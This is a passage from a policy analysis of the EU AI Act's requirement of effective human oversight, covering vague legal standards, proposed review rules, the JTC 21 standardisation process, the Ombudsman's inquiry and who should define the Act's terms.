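| Review | No right to a new decision | An answer within two weeks of the request, and correction or compensation if the decision infringed the worker's rights |

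Most of the extra precision concerns people, dates and procedures. The European Union's directive for platforms is about as open as Article 14 on the quality of oversight. It also relies on "effective oversight", and it doesn't define "sufficient" staff. A human must make any decision to close a courier's account, but the directive sets no minimum for how much that person has to read or think, so someone who confirms 300 closures in a morning might comply with the letter of that provision.

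Precise wording can also cause problems. Read literally, the rules require the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, but give it two weeks from the worker's request to answer. A courier who asks for a review 10 days after the decision could get a timely answer on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

The directive was perhaps easier to write because it covers one kind of work, where both sides are identifiable and workers may have representatives. It also rests on the EU's powers over working conditions, whereas the AI Act rests mainly on its powers over the internal market. But the variety of AI systems can't explain why the Act lacks the protection from dismissal, because benefits caseworkers, nurses and loan officers need it as much as a platform's reviewers do.

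The AI Act can also be precise, as when it requires two people to check a biometric match. Hart's theory suggests why a rule works there. Precise rules suit situations in which one feature matters so much that the circumstances rarely change anyone's mind, and his example is killing. A false match that gets somebody arrested is bad in nearly all circumstances, and an inspector only has to confirm that two people checked the match. Judging whether they checked it properly again requires a standard.

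### Fines for breaching an open duty

Legal certainty is the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them. It matters more when a breach is expensive, and a company that breaches its oversight duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms. Calero Valdez and colleagues report that developers want less ambiguity because the fines are roughly twice those under the GDPR. That comparison fits the Act's highest fines, which are for banned practices, but the maximum for oversight failures is below the GDPR's top rate of 4%. Even so, 3% of turnover is a large penalty to risk over the meaning of an undefined word.

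The law often accepts this kind of uncertainty. Drivers must take reasonable care, and as Hart notes, they may learn what that required only from a court, after an accident. This is tolerable because most people have a fair idea of what careful driving looks like, but few have a comparable idea of careful oversight of a scoring system. For such fields, Hart describes a method in which the legislature sets a general standard and withholds sanctions until a specialised body has spelled out what it means for each industry. The postponement of the high-risk rules has a similar effect for now, but the new start dates are fixed, whether or not anyone has spelled out the details by then.

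Until then, and perhaps afterwards, companies largely decide for themselves what counts as compliance. Under the Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people who work with AI in industry. Eleven complained of a lack of AI-specific standards, eleven said their field relies too much on good faith and assumptions, and five were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. The interviewees all worked in Ireland or the UK and came from the researchers' own networks, so their answers illustrate some practitioners' concerns but can't establish how common the problems are.

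Vagueness may also lead a careful company to overspend because it can't tell when it has done enough, while a careless one picks the cheapest reading of "effectively" and waits to see whether anyone objects.

### Five minutes per case

Legislators could add a sentence to Article 26: "The overseer shall spend at least five minutes on each case." Everyone could understand it, and an inspector could check compliance from the logs.

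| Case | Under the rule | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|
| A pensioner's one-page renewal, properly checked in 30 seconds | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A doctor who rejects an absurd insulin dose after ten seconds | Forbidden | Allowed, and urgent |
| A self-employed claimant with three bank accounts, skimmed in five minutes | Allowed | Forbidden, since the file needs about 20 |
| A file left open for five minutes while the caseworker answers emails | Allowed | Forbidden |
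| A file read closely by a caseworker whose manager bans overrides | Allowed | Forbidden |

The errors also add up. An office might receive 240 files a day, of which 168 are renewals that need two minutes each and 72 are difficult claims that need 20. If it gives every file five minutes, it pays for 20 hours of review a day and wastes 8.4 of them on renewals. The difficult claims, which matter most, still get 18 hours less than they need.

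If legislators amended the rule to require two minutes for renewals and 20 for difficult claims, they would have to define "difficult", and offices would have a reason to classify as many files as possible as renewals. Adding "unless a shorter time is sufficient" would make the rule depend on the word "sufficient", which is no clearer than "effectively".

One advantage of the crude rule is that it would immediately outlaw giving one caseworker 240 files a day, which the present text may or may not do. Even a bad rule can protect more people than a good standard if inspectors enforce only the rule. Some simpler rules would also rarely go wrong, such as one that bars anyone from confirming a refusal without opening the claimant's documents. That wouldn't make anyone read them, but it is hard to think of a case in which an office should be free to skip this step.

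### Test, publish, justify

A procedural rule can state precisely what an organisation must do to find out whether its oversight works, without fixing the answer in advance. It might read: "Before first use and once a year afterwards, the deployer shall test how many known errors its overseers detect under their normal workload, publish the result and the time per case, and justify the remaining risk."

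The benefits office would then plant 200 wrong recommendations among invented claims. If its caseworkers had two minutes per file and caught 72 of the errors, the office would have to publish the time limit and the 36% detection rate, and explain why it accepts missing almost two thirds of such errors. That would be much harder to explain if a neighbouring town reported 57% with seven minutes per file. Legislators would not need to know in advance that seven minutes was better than two. A hospital could follow the same requirement for its insulin pumps by measuring how fast doctors respond to false readings.

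The results would also make "effectively" less vague over time. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows a court will probably rely on a particular government study, the effect is almost the same as if the law contained the study's findings. Fifty published test results for housing benefit could have a similar effect, because a regulator or court would know what ordinary offices achieve. An office far below that level could hardly claim that a fine was unexpected.

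An office could game this test by planting only obvious errors, adding staff for the week of the test, or publishing the result where nobody looks. A statute can address some of these tricks in precise terms by requiring someone outside the office to choose the errors and the date, and by requiring results in a common format. Testing costs about the same for a small town as for a large one, so small towns might need to share it.

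The word "justify" is the weakest part. If any reason will do, the office can write "limited resources" every year and carry on. Somebody has to be able to reject a justification, and that person must again decide what "effectively" means, though now with a measured result to consider.

The same procedure partly works for human agency. If an office had to publish how its chatbot affects people's decisions to appeal, it would need to explain any drop in appeals among people with a strong case, whichever theory of autonomy its critics preferred. The procedure is less useful for the claimant who is content to depend on the chatbot. A test could show that she can no longer fill in the form herself, but people would still disagree about whether that needs a justification.

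## Who is writing the detailed rules now?

A committee called JTC 21 is writing most of the detail behind Article 14. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, set it up in June 2021. The committee's standard on human oversight was still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission, national regulators and the courts can also say what "effectively" requires, but they have hardly begun, apart from non-binding advice such as the Spanish agency's guide.

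Suppose a member of JTC 21 proposes a clause for software that decides on benefits: "The button that confirms a refusal shall stay inactive until the overseer has opened the claimant's documents." This settles one thing an overseer has to be able to do, though it doesn't define effective oversight. The clause has to get through drafting, a public enquiry, usually a vote, and an assessment by the Commission before it has any legal effect.

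### Two sentences on human oversight

The European Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. It first did so in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one based on the final Act. The new request gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, to deliver standards in ten areas. They missed the deadline by a wide margin.

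The instruction on human oversight is two short sentences calling for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. An earlier passage refers to specific oversight requirements for particular sectors, but the section on oversight contains none. The section on accuracy is more helpful because it explains the term and calls for accuracy measures suited to a system's purpose.

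JTC 21 therefore has a lot of freedom to define terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as "human oversight", as long as its definitions do not contradict the Act's intent or objectives. Under the request, it must also take the recitals fully into account, which gives it a reason to consider the reference to human agency in Recital 27. But the request covers only Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, so the Commission has not asked for standards on manipulation, impact assessments or the right to an explanation.

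The request also calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. A test with seeded errors could qualify. But the request also states that a standard can't deal with every use of AI, and calls for, at a minimum, a range of technical solutions from which the provider can choose. The clause about the button might therefore become one of several options, and a provider that found it inconvenient could pick another.

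### Drafting, enquiry and vote

JTC 21's working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is drafting the oversight standard. European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. In February 2026, the Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

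When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. Their representatives then normally hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures for the AI standards. These allow publication without a formal vote if the enquiry is positive, and let small groups finish delayed drafts, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's Task Group Inclusiveness. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reports.

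The public enquiry is probably outsiders' last good chance to change the clause about the button. A claimants' organisation might ask for the same safeguard when the software proposes to cut a payment, while a software company might object that some refusals depend on a single missing signature.

### The Commission's checklist

CEN and CENELEC then submit the finished standard to the Commission, which compares it with the Act and the request. For the AI standards, Commission staff, rather than outside consultants, make this comparison using a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission says a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements.

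That last criterion is awkward for Article 14, because any specific requirement implies a view about what the law demands. A standard stating that oversight is effective if overseers catch half of all errors would openly interpret the Act. The clause about the button also implies an interpretation, but it would be easier to accept because it only describes how the software behaves.

The Commission can reject a standard. It considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, for Article 17, on quality management, but decided against it because its concept of "risk" differs fundamentally from the Act's. In November, the European Ombudsman found in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful. She found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more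 transparent.

If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity then applies, but only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each standard must list those requirements in an annex called Annex Z. If the oversight standard's annex left out automation bias, a provider that followed every clause of the standard would still have to show separately that it met Article 14(4)(b).

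The presumption also applies only to the product. If the benefits software complied with the standard, the authorities would have to presume that its design met the requirements the standard covers. But the office could still breach Article 26 or the GDPR by giving its caseworkers two minutes per file.

After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that it does not fully meet the Act's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

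### Crushed rock and toy safety

The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled that private bodies can write texts that become part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), an Irish building company sued its supplier over crushed rock that had damaged a building in Dublin. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard that covered the rock.

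In 2016, the Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard. Such a standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, because complying with it has legal effects. The Court also relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring its development and checking the result. But it held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in the contract dispute. By analogy, a provider that followed the oversight standard might still lose a civil case to a customer.

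In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. In March 2024, the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must be able to find out what the law is.

The European Commission interprets both judgments as applying only after citation in the Official Journal. It considers that drafts, minutes and experts' comments have no legal effects and are not part of EU law. The clause about the button would therefore start as a private proposal and become part of EU law on the day the reference was published, even if its wording had not changed since the first draft. From then on, a national court could ask the Court of Justice what "opened the claimant's documents" means.

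### The oversight standard's timetable

JTC 21 first planned to cover human oversight in a broader draft, prEN 18229-1, which now covers only logging, the automatic recording of events (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists a new project from March on "Transparency and human oversight" (*prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The British draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 30 July with only human oversight left in the title.

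The German enquiry closed on 7 October. By early December, CEN and CENELEC did not appear to have published the results or a revised draft. BSI's page for *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* showed only four comments at one point, but people can also comment by email or through other national bodies.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how long the remaining steps could take. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. The dates for EN 18286 come from two iTeh Standards pages, *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence*, and from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The right-hand column applies the same intervals to the oversight standard, starting with the British draft.

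| Step | Quality management | Oversight at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 (actual date) |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | March 2027 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | April 2027 |
| Presumption of conformity applies | 14 October 2026 | July 2027 |

At this pace, providers of benefits, recruitment and credit software would have four to five months to use the cited standard before their duties start on 2 December 2027. Skipping the formal vote could save time, but a large number of critical comments could add more time than that would save.

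The logging standard suggests a slower pace. It entered its enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. If the oversight standard also took a year from enquiry to publication, and the Commission then took about as long to cite it as it did for the quality management standard, the citation would come in mid-October 2027. Providers would then have about seven weeks left, which is very little time to redesign a screen and retest it. They can start work from the draft, but they risk having to redo it if the final text is different.

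The request itself also expires on 28 February 2027, and CEN and CENELEC would not finish by then even at the faster pace. The Commission would presumably have to extend the request or replace it, as it did in 2025.

### Twenty minutes for a difficult claim

Suppose a second committee member proposes another clause: "The office shall allow at least 20 minutes for each difficult claim." This might help claimants more than the clause about the button, but it would probably fail the Commission's assessment. The checklist calls for requirements on the design and properties of a product, "not set to an economic operator and its competence or resources". The time for each file is a resource, and a caseworker's training falls under competence.

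Removing this criterion would not be enough, because the request does not ask for a standard on Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The criterion also can't be absolute, because the Commission cited the quality management standard, which is about how providers organise their work. However, Article 17 expressly requires such organisation from providers, whereas Article 14 is about how they design the system.

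This division makes sense for most products. A standard for ladders can specify how much weight a rung must hold without specifying how many roofers a company must employ. But human oversight depends on the staff as much as on the software, and the experiments give little reason to think that a good screen can make up for staff having no time to read it.

A design requirement can still affect working conditions to some extent. The software could limit how many files it releases to each caseworker per hour, or record how long each file stays open. The standard could also require providers to test oversight at a realistic workload and state that workload in the instructions. If the instructions gave a tested workload of 48 files per person per day, an inspector could ask why the office expected 240. Deployers have to follow the instructions, so the number would have some legal weight, even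 though the standard placed no obligations on the office.

However, a provider that wants to sell its software has a reason to promise that oversight is quick, and no design requirement will provide the additional caseworkers. For now, deployers rely on the general wording of Article 26(2), the provider's instructions, and advice from data protection authorities. The EDPS checklist covers staff and workload in far more detail than a product standard could, but a town doesn't have to follow it.

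### The international draft

A second, international standard on oversight is in progress. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105 Information technology* (2025) lists it as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" and gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for German comments. The same DIN committee is responsible for the German side of both drafts, so some of the same people are probably working on both.

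CEN and its international counterpart, ISO, try not to duplicate work. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that, under a 1991 cooperation agreement, the technical groundwork is often left to ISO, while the European standard connects it to EU law. Only the European standard has the Annex Z that leads to a presumption of conformity. The Commission's request lets JTC 21 draw on international standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

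Following ISO/IEC 42105 would therefore give an office no presumption of conformity. The office could still use the guidance to show that it had taken its duties seriously, which might help if an inspector later questioned what "necessary support" for overseers meant.

### What the Commission can write itself

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Commission does not appear to have published any on Article 14 by early December 2026. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes draft guidelines that discuss the role of human oversight, but those guidelines are about which systems count as high-risk and don't set out how well an overseer has to perform.

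The Omnibus adds two more documents. The European Parliament and Council want guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help companies combine the AI Act with the EU's product safety laws, and guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. The monitoring guidance could help oversight if it included instructions to collect data on overrides and missed errors, but the Omnibus doesn't require such instructions.

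Guidelines don't bind courts, and following them does not create a presumption of conformity. But authorities will usually follow them, and the European Commission can write them without waiting for a committee to agree. In February 2026, the Commission said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

Under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if, for example, CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable period. These create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

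The missed deadline already meets one of these conditions, but in February the Commission had no plans to write common specifications. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Waiting is understandable, since a rival text could discourage the experts still working on the standard, but it leaves the Commission less time to write specifications before December 2027.

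Common specifications for high-risk systems also cover only the requirements for the systems themselves, so the 20-minute clause could not go into them either. The Commission could cover it in guidelines that explain what "necessary support" in Article 26(2) means and give examples of reasonable workloads for common uses such as benefits. An office could depart from the examples, but it would have to explain why if the authority asked.

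### Authorities and courts

The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and, for EU institutions, the EDPS enforce the Act, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These authorities can't change Article 14, but each decision to fine or clear a company will show how they understand it.

For the benefits office, the division of work could be confusing. Suppose the supplier built the software on a general-purpose AI model it had developed itself. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the AI Office would generally supervise the supplier, while a national authority would supervise the town. The AI Office might find that the software makes effective oversight possible, and the national authority might find that nobody in the office oversees it effectively. Both could be right, but the supplier and the town could each cite an official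 decision when blaming the other. If the supplier had bought the model from an unrelated company, the national authority would normally supervise both the supplier and the town.

National authorities may also disagree with each other. The Omnibus recitals mention the risk of "divergent interpretation" and present standards and guidance as ways to reduce it. Without such standards or guidance, two minutes of review per file might be acceptable in one country and lead to a fine in another.

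Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a smaller role under the Act. They can ask the responsible authority for a provider's documents, and the Omnibus requires the authority to respond without undue delay. An equality body that suspected the benefits software of treating migrants unfairly could use the documents to see how the provider had tested oversight. It could then act under the laws it already enforces but could not issue a binding interpretation of Article 14.

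Article 22 GDPR already applies, so data protection authorities can examine the office today and decide that its two-minute reviews leave the decisions solely automated. Such a decision would bind the office unless a court overturned it. It would not interpret the AI Act, but an office that had to give its caseworkers more time under the GDPR would be unlikely to reduce that time in December 2027.

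The Court of Justice has the final say on these rules. When a national court asks, it can interpret Article 14 and any standard the Commission has cited, and it could decide that the Act requires more than the standard does. But somebody has to bring a suitable case first. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the Court did not decide the SCHUFA case until December 2023. If it takes equally long after Article 14 begins to apply, the first judgment on what "effectively" means for benefits software will come in mid-2033.

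## Who should decide what the terms mean?

If tests show that a benefits office's overseers catch 36% of the software's errors, further research can make that figure more precise but can't establish whether it is high enough. That depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment, and on how much the public should spend to prevent either. People who are good at measuring oversight therefore have no automatic right to decide what makes it effective.

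The table gives a rough comparison of the main candidates.

| Candidate | Competence | Legitimacy | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislators | Weighing interests, less so technical detail | Strongest | About three years for the AI Act | Voters and the Court of Justice |
| Commission | Legal staff and some technical staff | Indirect, through Parliament and governments | Months for guidelines | Parliament, Ombudsman, courts |
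| Standards committees | Product design and testing | Weak on value choices | Years | Their members and the Commission's review |
| Independent experts | Measuring what works | Weak on value choices | Months to years per study | Mainly other researchers |
| Claimants and civil society | What errors do to people | A strong stake, but no public mandate | Quick to comment, slow to master the procedure | Members and funders |
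| Workers' representatives | Workload and pressure in the office | Strong for caseworkers, not for claimants | Quick where they already exist | The workers they represent |
| Courts | Rights and individual cases | Strong on law, weaker on budgets | Slowest | Published reasons and, below the top court, appeals |

Independent experts could supply evidence for the definitions, but they have no better claim than anyone else to make the value judgments involved. A panel of psychologists, for example, could establish how quickly caseworkers start missing errors as their workload grows, but not how many evictions a saving is worth. The AI Act already has a Scientific Panel, though its tasks are mainly about general-purpose AI models.

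The Act also has an Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November, one from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, to represent commercial views, and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, to represent non-commercial views. JTC 21 has no such built-in balance, but its standards, unlike the Forum's advice, can give companies a presumption of conformity.

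Workers' representatives and claimants' groups know things that a standards committee probably doesn't, but they can disagree with each other. For example, a union will want more time per file and protection from blame for caseworkers, while a claimant may want to know which caseworkers confirm refusals in ten seconds.

### Value choices in technical standards

Harmonised standards previously dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed that the AI Act is the first law to use them to attest compliance with fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying.

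Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this approach in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they wrote that the real rule-making would arguably happen in standardisation. Private bodies would make value-laden choices, although they have little experience with fundamental rights and elected politicians have little control over them.

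Some critics accept that standards are useful. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), who has long taken part in standardisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex. She objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had strongly emphasised inclusiveness and the need for expertise in fundamental rights in its request to the standards bodies.

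The argument therefore depends on how far a committee can separate technical questions from value choices. The clause requiring the refusal button to stay locked until the caseworker opens the documents is mostly technical, while a clause requiring overseers to catch 60% of errors is mostly a value choice. Many clauses would be harder to classify, such as one that requires providers to test oversight with seeded errors but lists only wrongful payments. A product could pass that test even if its overseers missed every wrongful refusal.

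### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory looked for them online, mainly on LinkedIn. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group.

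The European Commission gave the European Ombudsman a different account in February 2026. It had no official statistics but cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the exact share or say how many experts had answered. The results are on an online platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't easily check them.

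The Commission had also taken a different position a year earlier. In a written response quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" but added that civil society was better represented than in standardisation for other safety laws.

Both counts could be accurate for the people they covered. Corporate Europe Observatory identified people who advertise their role or are mentioned by others, and it could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200 and the Observatory classified its 143 correctly, companies and consultancies made up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on who the other 57 were. The Observatory's data therefore can't show which side had the majority.

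The questionnaire's results may be skewed too. Experts who care about inclusiveness were perhaps more likely to answer a survey about it, especially as an ETUC representative chairs the task group.

The counts also depend on how people are categorized. A self-employed consultant might be a "consultancy" in one count and an "independent" in the other. Reclassifying only seven of the 24 consultants as independent would bring the corporate share of the 143 below half. Some of the 24 are clearly not independent, because they work for large firms such as Deloitte and Ernst & Young. But a consultant's clients can matter more than the job title, and consultants don't have to disclose who is paying them.

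The European Commission also defends a large role for industry, whatever the exact share. It argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes deep technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. This is a good reason to include companies. An engineer who builds benefits software knows, for example, whether it can hold back a refusal until someone releases it. But the argument doesn't justify giving companies a majority or hiding from the public whom each expert works for.

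### National delegations and their votes

The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because only national delegations vote on JTC 21's decisions. The delegations take positions agreed in national committees, and some national standards bodies publish who sits on those committees. The national figures are therefore more reliable than the LinkedIn count.

By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry makes up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4%. Two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 listed members come from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, while a small firm or a claimants' organisation can usually join one at most.

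Many members of the national committees do little. An officer on one of them told the group that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, so it's hard to tell how typical their experience is. However, a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described similar cases on the record.

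Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, which limits what an employer can gain from the post. But the head can influence how the committee reaches that position and how firmly the delegation defends it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It cited the Commission's rules for its own expert groups as a model.

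Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had made a similar point four years earlier. Anjinho also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content that standards bodies produce or how they produce it, a position that seemed hard to reconcile with the case law on harmonised standards.

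In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail, but said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The platform it can access shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would keep companies that develop AI out of JTC 21, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to the conflict rule, but not to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. About publishing them, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

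In her letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and promotes inclusiveness. But she thought important questions about transparency remained. The Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards, but had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more transparency.

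On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The title of her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), mentions only the request for transparency.

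Both sides can therefore claim some success. The decision supports the Commission's account of its conduct, which was the subject of the inquiry, but it doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The suggestions aren't binding, and the oversight standard may be finished before they have much effect.

### Money and seats for civil society

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation gives four interests a right to representation, and the EU funds one organisation for each. These are called "Annex III organisations" after Annex III of that regulation, not Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. They can take part in discussions but can't vote. The European Commission gave them the following average grants per year, which cover all their standardisation work, not just AI.

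| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that hosts risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

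The total is about €4.2 million. Almost 40% of it goes to the organisation for small businesses and less than a tenth to the trade unions. An evaluation the Commission published in June 2025 found that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant can pay for an organisation's current work without enabling it to keep up with companies that send several people.

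Participants need time and access as well as money. Someone at a non-profit told the group that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Giorgi said that collecting ETUC's feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. The four organisations also don't have automatic access to the international committees where much of the groundwork is done. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives outsiders little information about drafts in progress. It refers readers to their national standards bodies for details because the projects are confidential.

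None of the four organisations has the job of representing benefit claimants. ETUC can speak for caseworkers and ANEC speaks for consumers, but a person applying for housing benefit isn't acting as a consumer. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also takes part in JTC 21 and is probably the closest claimants have to a representative. But it is concerned with discrimination, and an office can wrongly refuse people of every background at the same rate.

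### Does participation change the outcome?

Taking part doesn't guarantee influence. The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where anyone can comment on draft federal rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

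This suggests that the balance of participants matters, and that a public enquiry alone is unlikely to correct an imbalance. But the study covers American agencies, and companies may have succeeded partly because they proposed specific, workable changes. A claimants' organisation that submits a fully drafted clause about the refusal button might do better than one that asks for "stronger safeguards".

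JTC 21 offers weaker but more direct evidence. International AI standards use a definition of risk that, according to an expert who sits on both committees, would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody challenged it at the international level until the issue came up in JTC 21, which has more diverse members. Civil society participants also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. However, JTC 21 works under the AI Act and the international committee doesn't, so the law may explain the change better than the diversity of the members does. The Commission also rejected the international definition.

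Disagreement also takes time. According to the group, a dispute over whether to adopt the international quality management standard delayed JTC 21's work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the group's interviewees suspected large companies of causing delays on purpose. A committee with more diverse views will usually take longer to agree, though it would be unfair to blame civil society for all of the lost time.

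Members of the public can also give useful answers without joining a standards committee. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 people who spent five days considering the trade-off between accurate AI and AI that can explain its results. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

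The jurors thus drew a sensible distinction between uses, which a single rule for all high-risk systems would miss. They spent 180 person-days reaching their answers, not counting the time of the organisers and expert witnesses. That much time is practical for a question that affects every benefits office in a country, but not for every clause of a standard. The jurors were members of the general public, and few can have had personal experience of each situation, so a jury on housing benefit should include people who have claimed it.

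### The proposed standardisation regulation

The Commission proposed a regulation on 6 October 2026 to replace the 2012 standardisation regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal is meant to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and make it easier for smaller firms to take part. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications, which are rules it writes itself as a fallback. Companies could use interim results to help show conformity, and organisations other than the recognised European standards bodies could contribute.

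Interim results could have helped providers who are now waiting for the oversight standard. But even four years, the new target, is a long time for AI. Counted from the Commission's first request in May 2023, it would run until May 2027, only about half a year before the first high-risk duties apply.

According to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, the proposal also includes new transparency and inclusiveness requirements, a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal. The proposed transparency rules could matter more for JTC 21's successors than the Ombudsman's suggestions, because a regulation can oblige the standards bodies to publish information, while the Ombudsman can only ask the Commission to encourage them to do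 so.

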